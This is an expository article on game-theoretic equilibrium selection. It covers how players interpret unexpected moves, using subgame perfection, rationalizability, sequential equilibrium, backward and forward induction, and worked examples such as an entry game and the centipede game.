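# How players choose among equilibria when unexpected moves can be read in several ways

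## Games with several equilibria, types, and moves nobody expected

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player at every possible ending. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason. The theory's best-known prediction is an equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own plan. Many games have several equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach. In games that unfold over time, the answer can depend on how one player would interpret an unexpected move by another.

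### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that cannot be reached if the player follows the plan. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to such plans. A strategy is a best response to a belief about the other players if no alternative has a higher expected payoff under that belief. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use.

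The simplest case of several equilibria is a coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Ann picks up or down, Bob picks left or right, and each gets 1 if they play up and left or down and right, and 0 otherwise. Both of these pairs are equilibria, and neither player cares which one occurs, but they have to settle on the same one. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Much of their work on it proposes refinements, which are extra conditions meant to rule out the less convincing equilibria. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and whether every game has such an equilibrium.

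For games with moves in sequence, the basic refinement is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, provided the players know that play has reached that point. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. For example, a shopkeeper may threaten a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. If the war would hurt the shopkeeper more than sharing the trade, the shopkeeper would not start it once the rival had opened, so the threat cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

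### The running game

Bob moves first. He can take Out, which ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 2, or he can enter. If he enters, Ann sees this, and the two then choose simultaneously, Ann between Up and Down and Bob between Left and Right.

| After entry | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Up | Ann 4, Bob 1 | 0 each |
| Ann: Down | 0 each | Ann 1, Bob 4 |

After entry, the players play a "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about where. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) note in *Epistemic Game Theory* that Kreps and Wilson credited Kohlberg with the version that has an outside option.

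On its own, the simultaneous game has three equilibria. Up/Left and Down/Right are both equilibria because a player who switched alone would get 0. The third is mixed. If Ann plays Up with probability p, Bob expects p from Left and 4(1 − p) from Right. He is willing to randomise only when these are equal, at p = 4/5. If Bob plays Left with probability q, Ann expects 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, which are equal at q = 1/5. In this equilibrium, each player expects 4/5.

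Bob's first decision follows from what he expects after entry:

- If Down/Right would follow, entering pays him 4, so he enters.
- If Up/Left would follow, entering pays him 1, so he takes Out.
- If the mixed equilibrium would follow, entering pays him 4/5, so he again takes Out.

These are the three subgame-perfect equilibria. An onlooker could not tell the last two apart, because in both Bob leaves and Ann never moves.

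The game has other Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. Suppose Ann plans Up, and Bob plans to take Out but would have chosen Right had he entered. Neither gains by changing plans, because Bob would get at most 1 by entering, and Ann gets 2 whatever she plans if Bob stays out. Yet Up against Right is not an equilibrium of the subgame. More generally, Bob has no reason to enter if Ann plans to play Up with probability at least 1/2. Subgame perfection narrows this range to two cases, but it does not determine whether Bob enters or stays out.

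### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Repetition with no known last round changes this. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one; it can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Consider permanent retaliation, the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and defecting ever after. Against an opponent who uses it, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation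 does at least as well when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

that is, when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible too, because once both players expect defection for good, neither gains by cooperating alone. So permanent retaliation by both is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for patient enough players. Unconditional defection by both is another, at any δ. Here too the cooperative equilibrium rests on behaviour that, if all goes well, nobody ever observes.

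### Three meanings of "type"

Players are often unsure about one another. What Bob does depends on what he thinks Ann wants, on what he thinks she thinks he wants, and so on without end. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi proposed containing this regress by giving each player a "type" that sums up the player's private information and determines the player's beliefs about the other players' types. Every further layer of belief can then be worked out from these beliefs. The word "type" is now used for three different things.

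A payoff type is a player's private information about what the player wants or what outcomes are worth. For instance, Bob might secretly value Out at 0. An epistemic type fully describes what a player believes, at every point of the game, about the others' strategies and beliefs. Two epistemic types of Bob can have identical payoffs and differ only in whether they expect Ann to play Up or Down. A behavioural type is a complete rule of play, rational or not, that one player attributes to another, such as "always enters and goes Left" or permanent retaliation.

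An epistemic type encodes a hierarchy of beliefs. Ann's first-order belief is a probability distribution over Bob's strategies. Her second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of one of Bob's strategies and one of his possible first-order beliefs. Dekel and Siniscalchi show why the pairing matters with an example that carries over to the game after entry. Suppose Ann thinks Left and Right are equally likely, and also thinks Bob is equally likely to be sure of Up or sure of Down. These two separate distributions don't determine whether she thinks Bob is rational. She regards him as rational if she thinks he plays Left when he is sure of Up, but as giving up his payoff if she thinks he plays Left when he is sure of Down.

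Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single type structure can hold every coherent hierarchy of this kind, meaning every hierarchy whose layers do not contradict one another. Most applications use a much smaller structure, and so assume that the players all take it for granted that the missing beliefs do not occur. Brandenburger and Friedenberg's justification, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that players share a context, such as a history or conventions, that leads them to rule some beliefs out. This is reasonable for people who grew up playing the same game, but much less so for strangers.

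### What common belief in rationality leaves open

A player is rational here if their strategy is a best response to their own beliefs, which need not be correct. Common belief in rationality means that everyone is certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on without end.

An elimination procedure finds the strategies that fit these assumptions. Zoble (2025) states it for two players, i and j, in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*. Let Xᵢⁿ be player i's remaining strategies after n rounds. Then Xᵢⁿ⁺¹ consists of the members of Xᵢⁿ that are a best response to some belief about j concentrated on Xⱼⁿ. The strategies that survive every round are called rationalizable, a concept that Bernheim and Pearce proposed independently in 1984. In finite games, they are exactly the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief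 in rationality.

Sometimes the procedure narrows the choices considerably. In a three-by-three game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Bob's strategies gives him a lower payoff than another whatever Ann does, so the procedure eliminates it. One of Ann's strategies was worth choosing only against that strategy, so the procedure eliminates hers too. Four combinations of strategies remain, but only two of them are equilibria.

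When the simultaneous game that follows Bob's entry is taken on its own, the procedure removes nothing, because Up is a best response to Left, Left to Up, Down to Right and Right to Down. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play Left, certain that he plays it because he is certain of Up, and so on up the hierarchy. Suppose Bob is certain, in the same way, that they will play Down/Right. Ann then plays Up and Bob plays Right. Both are rational and each is certain of the other's rationality at every level, yet both get 0 because their beliefs do not match. The assumption of rationality does not require matching beliefs. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that equilibrium behaviour cannot arise from strategic reasoning alone. Something else has to align the players' beliefs, perhaps a shared convention or learning from repeated play.

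### Beliefs after an event of probability zero

Sequential games are harder because players must revise their beliefs as they see moves. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of E given D is the prior probability of E and D together, divided by the prior probability of D. Suppose Ann initially gives probability 0.90 to Out, 0.06 to entry followed by Left, and 0.04 to entry followed by Right. If Bob enters, she divides 0.06 by 0.10, the total probability of entry, and now gives Left a probability of 0.6.

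If Ann was certain of Out, the same calculation divides zero by zero, and the rule gives no answer. Replacing the zeros with very small numbers produces an answer, but it depends entirely on the ratio of those numbers, for which Ann may never have had any grounds. For example, with six chances in a million for entry and Left, and four in a million for entry and Right, the rule again returns 0.6.

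A conditional probability system records what a player would believe in such cases. It is a set of beliefs, one for each point the game could reach. Write μ(E | C) for the probability the player gives to E on learning C. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, states two requirements. The first is that on learning C the player gives C probability 1. The second is the chain rule: whenever E is part of D and D is part of C,

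μ(E | C) = μ(E | D) × μ(D | C).

If μ(D | C) is positive, dividing the equation by it gives Bayes' rule. If μ(D | C) is zero, both sides are zero for any value of μ(E | D), so the equation doesn't restrict that value. De Vito says that the player must then revise the earlier belief rather than update it. After adopting a new belief, the player must follow Bayes' rule until the next surprise.

This means that if Ann was certain of Out, she can assign any probability q between 0 and 1 to Left after Bob enters. Her expected payoff is 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, so she plays Up if q is above 1/5 and Down if it is below. Bob stays out if he foresees Up and enters if he foresees Down. The outcome of the game can therefore depend on a belief that Ann would hold only in a situation she considers impossible.

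Several widely used solution concepts make players' beliefs about unexpected moves part of the equilibrium itself. Milchtaich (2026) objects to this in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*. In his example, player 1 should take Out but may instead go L or R, and player 2 learns only that player 1 did not take Out. Player 2's planned reply is best if player 1 chose R, but it is just as reasonable to believe that player 1 chose L, which would call for the other reply. Milchtaich points out that equilibrium strategies have to be justified, while beliefs of this kind are largely arbitrary. He also does not think these beliefs can be part of a self-enforcing convention, because equilibrium play never reaches the point where anyone would hold them. His own concept accepts an action at an unreached point only if it is best under every belief consistent with the players' strategies. As a result, some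 games have no equilibrium of this kind.

### Four readings of Bob's entry

Suppose Ann expected Up/Left to follow any entry, and was therefore sure that Bob would take Out. If Bob enters anyway, the conditional probability system does not restrict her belief about his next choice, so her reply depends on how she explains his entry.

He may have entered by mistake, in which case Ann learns nothing from it about what comes next. She still expects Left and plays Up. Subgame-perfect equilibrium treats every deviation this way, since it evaluates each subgame using the players' original strategies, regardless of how play got there.

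Ann can also read Bob's entry as deliberate. Bob gave up a sure 2, and Left could give him at most 1, so entering makes sense only if he plans to play Right, which could give him 4. Ann then expects Right and plays Down. This reasoning is called forward induction. Its usual formal basis is strong belief, which here means that Ann keeps believing that Bob is rational as long as his moves are consistent with it.

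A third possibility is that Bob follows a different convention. Where he comes from, people may always enter and settle on Down/Right, so his move was ordinary to him. Ann's reply is again Down, but for a different reason. If Out gave Bob only 1/2, he could also do better than Out by entering and playing Left, so the argument from his sacrifice would no longer work, but the argument from convention would be unaffected.

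Finally, Bob may be a different kind of player from the one Ann had in mind, and her best reply depends on which kind he is. If he values Out at 0, she learns nothing from his entry about whether he will play Left or Right. If he chooses between Left and Right by tossing a coin, q is 1/2 and she should play Up. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe a similar argument by Reny, that an observer who was certain another player was rational may reasonably give up that belief after a surprising move. Whether common knowledge of rationality leads to subgame-perfect play has been in dispute for decades, and the conflicting answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rest on different views of how players should revise their beliefs after such moves.

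An unexpected defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be read in the same four ways. A player who retaliates permanently responds to all four in the same way, and if the defection was only a slip, each player loses 2 in every round after the retaliation starts.

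## Treating an unexpected move as a slip

If Ann takes Bob's entry for a mistake, she still expects Left and plays Up. There is a good argument for this reasoning. Once Bob is in, he has lost the 2 from Out whichever way he plays, so a rational Bob chooses between Left and Right by considering only what Ann will do. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, connect the idea that unexpected moves are unintended departures from a plan with the idea that predictions about the rest of a game should depend only on the rest of the game. Harsanyi and Selten made the second idea a formal requirement in 1988. This requirement lets an analyst solve a long game from its last moves backwards, without keeping track of how play might have reached each point.

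Most formal models cannot represent accidents, because they assume that players always do what they plan to do. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) describes a player's plan and behaviour separately. In this model, a player is rational if the plan is optimal and the behaviour follows it. In the running game, Ann might think that Bob planned to take Out, and to play Left if he entered. When he enters, she concludes that he failed to carry out the first part of his plan, but she still expects him to carry out the second.

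No move by Bob can refute this belief about his plan, since any move could have departed from it. That makes the belief easy to maintain, but it also means Ann never learns from experience. Even if Bob slipped at every move, she would still expect him to follow his plan at the next one.

### Common belief in future rationality

Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, develops a version of this reasoning in which Ann does not have to decide whether Bob slipped. He assumes only that, at every point in the game, players expect their opponents to choose rationally from then on.

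Ann believes in Bob's future rationality if, at every point where she might have to move, she gives positive probability only to pairs of a strategy and an epistemic type of Bob in which the strategy is optimal, given that type's beliefs, at that point and at every later one. Bob's choices at the same time as Ann's count as future choices. Common belief in future rationality adds that Ann always believes that Bob believes in her future rationality, that he believes that she believes in his, and so on without end. Neither condition restricts what she believes about the reasons for his past moves.

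Players can satisfy this condition in any game, whatever has happened so far. Perea (2010) shows in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* that a player who satisfies it also believes at every point that the others do. Ann therefore never has to conclude from a surprise that Bob is a less sophisticated reasoner than she thought.

### Backward dominance, step by step

Perea's backward dominance procedure finds the strategies that fit this condition. It uses strict dominance, in which one strategy, possibly mixed, gives the player a higher payoff than another against everything the opponents might still do.

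1. For each point in the game, list every player's strategies that could lead there.
2. At each point, remove a strategy if another strictly dominates it in the list for that point, or in the list for any later point, where its owner has to move.
3. Repeat this with the shortened lists until there is nothing left to remove.
4. The strategies that remain in the list for the start of the game are the survivors.

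When a strategy is removed at one point in the game, it is also removed at earlier points, but not at later ones. Even if a strategy makes no sense at the start, an opponent who sees the player using it may still expect the player to continue with it.

Perea's own example shows how this works. Player 1 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If player 1 continues, the two choose simultaneously, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

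| | Player 2: e | Player 2: f | Player 2: g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

The first round removes continuing with c from the list at the start, because it gives player 1 at most 2 and stopping gives 3, but c stays in the list for the later point. The first round also removes g from both lists, since e and f both give player 2 more. Without g, continuing with d gives player 1 only 1, which is less than the 3 from stopping and the 2 from c, so the second round removes d from both lists. Only c now remains after player 1 continues. Player 2 gets 2 from e and 1 from f against c, so the third round removes f.

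Under this procedure, player 1 stops, and player 2 would play e if player 1 continued. Player 2 would treat continuing as a mistake and still expect c. Under forward induction, player 2 would instead look for a deliberate reason for the move and play f.

The strategies that survive the procedure match exactly those allowed by common belief in future rationality only if players need not update by Bayes' rule from one point to the next. The result also depends on the order of moves, even when nobody can see what the others have chosen. In another of Perea's 2010 examples, one strategy survives for each player if they choose simultaneously, but two survive for each if player 1 chooses first and player 2 does not observe the choice. In the second case, player 2's belief in future rationality does not cover player 1's choice, because player 1 has already made it.

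### The running game

Bob has three strategies at the start: Out, In-Left and In-Right. Ann has Up and Down. After Bob enters, his remaining strategies are In-Left and In-Right, and Ann still has Up and Down.

In-Left gives Bob at most 1 and Out gives him 2, so the first round removes In-Left from the list at the start. But In-Left stays in the list after entry, because Out is no longer available and Left is Bob's best response if he expects Up.

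The second round removes nothing. At the start, Bob does better with Out if Ann will play Up, and with In-Right if she will play Down. After entry, Ann does better with Up if Bob plays Left, and with Down if he plays Right. Out, In-Right, Up and Down all survive, so the procedure does not select an outcome. It even allows Bob to enter and play Right while Ann plays Up, which leaves both with 0. Requiring Bayes' rule would not help, because Ann can be certain at first that Bob will choose Out, and certain after he enters that he will play Left, without violating the rule.

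Ann can therefore think that Bob slipped and will play Left, or that he entered on purpose and will play Right. Catonini and Penta argue more generally that backward induction reasoning does not determine whether a surprising move was a mistake or a deliberate choice, unless one also assumes that the players are in equilibrium. Belief in Bob's future rationality allows Ann to keep the same expectation of him after he enters, but does not require her to. Becerril-Borja and Perea later strengthened this condition in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality* by adding a limited belief that opponents also chose rationally in the past.

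### Trembles and sequential equilibrium

Equilibrium theory usually does make Ann keep her earlier expectation. In 1975 Selten proposed that players try to follow their equilibrium strategies but may "tremble", choosing any available action with some small probability. Every point in the game is then reached with positive probability, so Bayes' rule always determines what a player should believe there. The theorist takes the limit of these beliefs as the probability of trembling shrinks to zero.

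Suppose that in the equilibrium where Bob plans to play Out, and Left if he enters, he enters by mistake with probability ε and, once inside, plays Right by mistake with probability ε. After entry, Ann assigns Left probability 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so she plays Up.

This result depends on the two trembles being independent. Suppose instead that Bob trembles between whole plans, choosing In-Right with probability ε and In-Left with probability ε². The probability of Right after entry is then ε/(ε + ε²), or 1/(1 + ε), which also approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Ann now plays Down, although Bob's mistakes are just as rare as before. Selten avoided this problem by treating each player's separate decisions as if different agents made them.

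David Kreps and Robert Wilson used the same device in 1982 to define sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives as some set of trembles shrinks to zero. Each strategy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. All three subgame-perfect equilibria of the running game meet these conditions.

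When several deviations could have led to the same information set, the theorist's choice of trembles determines the player's belief about which one occurred, because the definition does not specify which kind of slip is more likely.

### Which explanations of a surprise are reasonable

Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium replaces this choice with a rule of parsimony. An explanation of how play reached an unexpected point may include a deviation only if the explanation's other deviations could not account for reaching that point on their own.

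For example, suppose four players are all supposed to choose R, and a fifth learns only that exactly two of them did. The other two must have chosen L, and they could be any of six pairs. Each pair is a parsimonious explanation, and Milchtaich treats all six as reasonable. The fifth player's action has to be best under each one.

Each parsimonious belief is the limit of some set of trembles, and every belief that trembles can produce at an information set is a weighted average of the parsimonious ones. A set of strategies is therefore an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium under every belief system that trembles can produce.

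Requiring a parsimonious explanation of past moves also prevents that explanation from contradicting what players expect of future moves. Kreps and Garey Ramey constructed a game in 1987 in which chance decides whether player 1 or player 3 moves before player 2, and the other moves afterwards. Both should quit when their turn comes. Player 2's equilibrium reply makes sense only if player 2 thinks either of them may have gone on instead of quitting, yet it also assumes that the one who moves later will quit.

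In an example from Milchtaich, the difference affects the players' payoffs. A dollar bill is in a blue box or a yellow box, with equal probability. A seller knows which, and offers to tell a buyer for a price. The buyer may open only one box, and can expect 1/2 by guessing. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a more permissive relative of sequential equilibrium, the seller's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2. For example, the buyer can hold the price down to 0.10 by treating any other price as a sign that the bill is in the blue box, refusing to pay, and opening that box. But a seller who knew that the bill was in the yellow box could also have asked the unexpected price. If the buyer has to allow for both explanations, the seller's payoff can only be 1/2. Milchtaich derives this result using a version of his concept that can leave some replies unspecified, because an agnostic equilibrium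 in single strategies does not always exist.

In the running game, parsimony supports reading Bob's entry as a slip, but it does not rule out the rival equilibrium. If Bob was supposed to take Out, and to play Left if he entered, then his entry alone explains why Ann has to move, so she still expects Left. The equilibrium in which he enters and plays Right is also consistent with parsimony, since his entry is then expected. Milchtaich accepts that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing, because a player who gives up an outside option may be aiming for a better equilibrium.

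### The centipede game

Backward induction gives a definite answer in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The best-known test is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue, and the total payoff grows as they go on. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a version with three moves. Let Bob move first and last, with Ann in between:

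| How play ends | Bob | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Bob stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Bob continues, Ann stops | 1 | 3 |
| Bob and Ann continue, Bob stops | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 5 |

At the last move Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he stops. Ann therefore gets 2 if she continues and 3 if she stops, so she stops too. Bob then gets 1 if he continues at the start and 2 if he stops, so he stops at once. Both players would have done better if each had continued once.

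Backward dominance gives the same answer. Perea proved that common belief in future rationality leads to the backward induction strategies in every game of perfect information without relevant payoff ties, meaning ties that leave a player indifferent between different outcomes they could bring about. If Bob had such a tie, getting 4 from either choice at the last move, Ann would want to stop if he was going to stop and continue if he was going to continue. Backward induction would then have two solutions, one in which Bob stops at once and one in which nobody stops. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies games with such ties when players guard against the worst possible continuation. Ann would then take the sure 3, since continuing might bring her only 2.

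### Aumann's theorem and the backward induction paradox

In 1995 Robert Aumann proved that, in games of perfect information without relevant ties, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) sets out the proof. Aumann starts from a set of possible states, each specifying every player's strategy. A player knows which group of states contains the true one, but not which state in the group it is. Players are rational if, at every point in the game, they know of no other strategy that would give them more from there on. This must hold even at points that play will never reach.

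The proof works backwards. In the centipede game, Bob knows stopping at the last move brings him 4 instead of 3, so if he is rational, his strategy is to stop there. Ann knows he is rational, so she knows continuing would bring her 2 instead of 3, and her strategy is also to stop. Bob knows all this, so he stops at the first move.

The difficulty with Ann's step is that she moves only if Bob has continued, and common knowledge of rationality implies that he does not. If she does get to move, something she took for granted was false, and she may well doubt that Bob will choose rationally at his last move. Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Kaushik Basu and others developed this objection in the 1980s.

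Suppose Ann thinks Bob will continue again with probability p. Her expected payoff from continuing is then 2(1 − p) + 5p = 2 + 3p, compared with 3 from stopping, so she does at least as well by continuing if p is 1/3 or more. Bob can anticipate this. If he thinks Ann will continue with probability q, his expected payoff from continuing at the start and stopping at the end is (1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q, compared with 2 from stopping at once, so he does at least as well by continuing if q is 1/3 or more. It can therefore be rational for Bob to continue because Ann would take it as a sign that he is not rational, which is known as the backward induction paradox.

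This works only if Ann doubts Bob's rationality. If she thought he had continued deliberately, hoping she would continue too, she would expect him to stop at the last move and take 4. She would then stop, as backward induction predicts.

Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar argument in 1989 about a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Backward induction implies defection in every round, but a player might cooperate early to signal willingness to continue, and the other might cooperate in return for a while.

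Robert Stalnaker objected to Aumann's definition of rationality because it involves reasoning about points that a player knows play will never reach. He constructed a model in which rationality is common knowledge and the players do not reach the backward induction outcome. Joseph Halpern later showed that the two results are compatible because they use different definitions of rationality at unreached points. To judge whether Ann is rational at such a point, Stalnaker looks at the most similar state in which she gets to move, and in that state she may have different beliefs about Bob.

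Belief in future rationality avoids the contradiction because it includes no belief about Bob's first move. When he continues, Ann can treat the move as a mistake, or leave it unexplained, and still believe that he will prefer 4 to 3. Battigalli and De Vito prove a similar result about plans. They assume it is true, and commonly believed at every point, that players plan optimally and expect one another to follow their plans from then on. In games of perfect information without relevant ties, the players' plans then match backward induction. Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, relies less on hypothetical beliefs. His model specifies only what players believe when they actually have to move, and it still yields the backward induction outcome in these games.

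Ann can even maintain that Bob's first move was rational. In Perea's (2004) *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, players respond to a surprise by making the smallest possible change to their beliefs about what the opponent wants. Ann might conclude that Bob dislikes stopping immediately more than she had thought but still prefers 4 to 3 at the end, so she would stop.

These replies show that Ann can keep trusting Bob's last move without being inconsistent, but not that she would be wrong to doubt it. Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that the paradox can arise only when the same player moves more than once, because the first move may then be evidence about the second. Suppose instead that a third player, Carol, makes the last move and has the same payoffs as Bob. If Ann's beliefs about Bob and Carol are independent, Bob's surprising move gives her no information about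 Carol. She expects Carol to stop, so she stops herself, and the paradox disappears.

Selten treats each of a player's decisions as made by a separate agent, so an unexpected move by Bob is not evidence about his later moves. This is reasonable if Bob's hand slipped, but much less so if he continued because he had misunderstood the payoffs, since he will probably still misunderstand them at his last move.

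## Treating an unexpected move as deliberate

If Ann thinks Bob entered deliberately, she expects him to play Right, the only choice that could bring him more than the 2 he gave up, so she plays Down. This forward induction reasoning conflicts with the idea that predictions about the rest of a game should depend only on what remains of it. The remaining game is the same whether Bob turned down 2 or had no alternative to entering, but under forward induction Ann treats the two cases differently because the payoff he turned down is evidence of what he expects.

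### The case for forward induction

Kohlberg and Mertens thought a self-enforcing equilibrium had to satisfy backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Iterated dominance means that a solution should survive the removal of dominated strategies. In the running game, Out dominates In-Left. Once In-Left is removed, Ann can only face Right, so Down is better for her than Up if Bob enters and no worse if he doesn't. Once Up is removed, Bob gets 4 from In-Right and 2 from Out.

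Invariance means that a solution should not change when a player gains a redundant option, such as one that only copies a mixture of strategies the player already had. In the running game, invariance and backward induction together are enough to produce forward induction. Suppose that Bob, after turning down an immediate Out, can use a device that takes Out with probability 3/4 and plays In-Right with probability 1/4. This option is redundant because he could already randomise this way himself. If Bob enters, Ann sees that he has entered but not whether he used the device.

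If Ann plays Up, the device is worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 to Bob, and if she plays Down, it is worth 1.5 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.5. In-Left is worth 1 and 0, respectively. The device therefore dominates In-Left in the subgame that begins when Bob turns down the immediate Out, so no equilibrium of that subgame includes In-Left. Each of his other two options brings Ann into the game with positive probability, and she then always faces Right, so she plays Down. Bob then does best with In-Right. The game now has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the device only randomizes between Out and In-Right, which Bob could already do himself.

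*On Forward Induction* proves a general result of this kind for two-player games in which players remember what they knew and did. Anyone who accepts invariance and the paper's version of backward induction, which is stronger than subgame perfection, must also accept forward induction. Someone who thinks Bob slipped can still reject invariance, because people's mistakes may well depend on how their choices are laid out.

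In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what follows from the players' rationality and the information they have, without assuming an equilibrium. He found that the order of moves can rule out some unreasonable Nash equilibria. In *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996), Pierpaolo Battigalli later stated the idea behind many such arguments as a "rationalization principle", which holds that a player should always try to interpret what she learns about her opponents' behaviour on the assumption that they are rational.

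### Strong belief

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, made "always try" precise. Let E be a hypothesis about Bob, expressed as a set of pairs of a strategy and an epistemic type. For each point h in the game, let [h] be the set of pairs that allow play to reach h. Ann strongly believes E if E is not empty and, at every h,

if E and [h] have a member in common, then μ(E | h) = 1.

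In other words, she is certain of E at the start and stays certain until she sees something that E rules out. After that, the definition does not restrict her beliefs. Belief in future rationality, by contrast, must hold whatever she sees, but it does not require her to explain past moves.

Strong belief, unlike ordinary certainty, is not monotonic. If Ann is certain of E, and E implies F, then she is certain of F, but she can strongly believe E without strongly believing F. Let E be "Bob is rational and expects Up", and let F be "Bob is rational". If E is true, Bob takes Out, so his entry refutes E. Ann can then conclude that he is irrational and expect Left without violating strong belief in E. But entry does not refute F, since a rational Bob who expected Down would enter, so her conclusion does violate strong belief in F.

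For the same reason, she cannot strongly believe "Bob is rational" and "Bob expects Up" as two separate hypotheses. Entry is compatible with each one alone, so strong belief would require her to keep both after he enters. But together they imply that he stays out, so she has to decide which to give up.

### The running game, round by round

Common strong belief in rationality is defined in steps. Let A¹ be the set of Ann's strategy-type pairs in which she is rational, and let B¹ be the corresponding set for Bob. Then Aᵐ⁺¹ is the set of pairs in Aᵐ in which Ann strongly believes Bᵐ, and Bᵐ⁺¹ is the set of pairs in Bᵐ in which Bob strongly believes Aᵐ. Common strong belief in rationality means that Ann's pair is in every Aᵐ and Bob's is in every Bᵐ.

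Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, apply this to the running game. If the players can hold any beliefs at all, these strategies remain:

| Round | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up, Down | Out, In-Right |
| 2 | Down | Out, In-Right |
| 3 | Down | In-Right |

The first round eliminates In-Left because no belief about Ann makes it worth choosing. In the second, Ann strongly believes that Bob is rational. Since a rational Bob might enter, she keeps this belief when he does, expects Right and plays Down. In the third, Bob strongly believes that Ann reasons in this way, so he expects a payoff of 4 from entering and no longer chooses Out. From then on, Ann expects Bob to enter, although his entry was supposed to surprise her.

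### Extensive-form rationalizability

The same rounds can be run on strategies alone, without describing anyone's type. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal, under some conditional probability system, at every point it allows play to reach. Under that system, whenever an opponent's observed moves fit at least one strategy that survived the previous round, the player must be certain that the opponent is using such a strategy. Strategies that survive every round are extensive-form rationalizable. Pearce introduced the concept, and this version is Battigalli and Siniscalchi's.

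By their theorem, the strategies that survive n + 1 rounds are exactly those that rational players can use when they satisfy n layers of strong belief. The strategies that survive every round are exactly those consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality.

The theorem requires a complete type structure, in which every possible system of conditional beliefs about the other player's strategies and types belongs to some type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed in 1999 how to construct one for any finite game. The condition matters because Ann can explain Bob's entry as rational only if the structure contains a type of Bob for whom entering is rational. If every type of Bob expects Up, entering is rational for none of them, and Ann's strong belief in his rationality doesn't restrict what she believes once he has entered.

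Battigalli and Siniscalchi present the theorem as a way to see what extensive-form rationalizability assumes, so that its users can judge whether those assumptions are plausible in a given situation. They do not claim the theorem shows that the concept is the right way to analyse every game.

### The same outcome as backward induction, but different beliefs

In games of perfect information without relevant ties, forward and backward induction lead to the same outcome. They may still disagree about what would happen if someone deviated. Battigalli and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game from Reny. Let Bob move first, and let the players take turns to stop or continue:

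| How play ends | Bob | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Bob stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| Ann stops at her first move | 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at his second move | 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Under backward induction, Ann would stop at the last move, so Bob would stop just before it. Ann would therefore stop at her first move, so Bob stops at once and gets 3.

Under forward induction, Ann considers why Bob might have continued. If he meant to stop at his second move, he could get at most 2, less than the 3 he gave up by continuing. Continuing makes sense only if he hopes to reach the end and get 4. She therefore expects him to continue again, so she continues at her first move and stops at her second, which gives her 3. Bob foresees that he won't get 4 by continuing, so he stops at once, as before, although Ann's plan is different.

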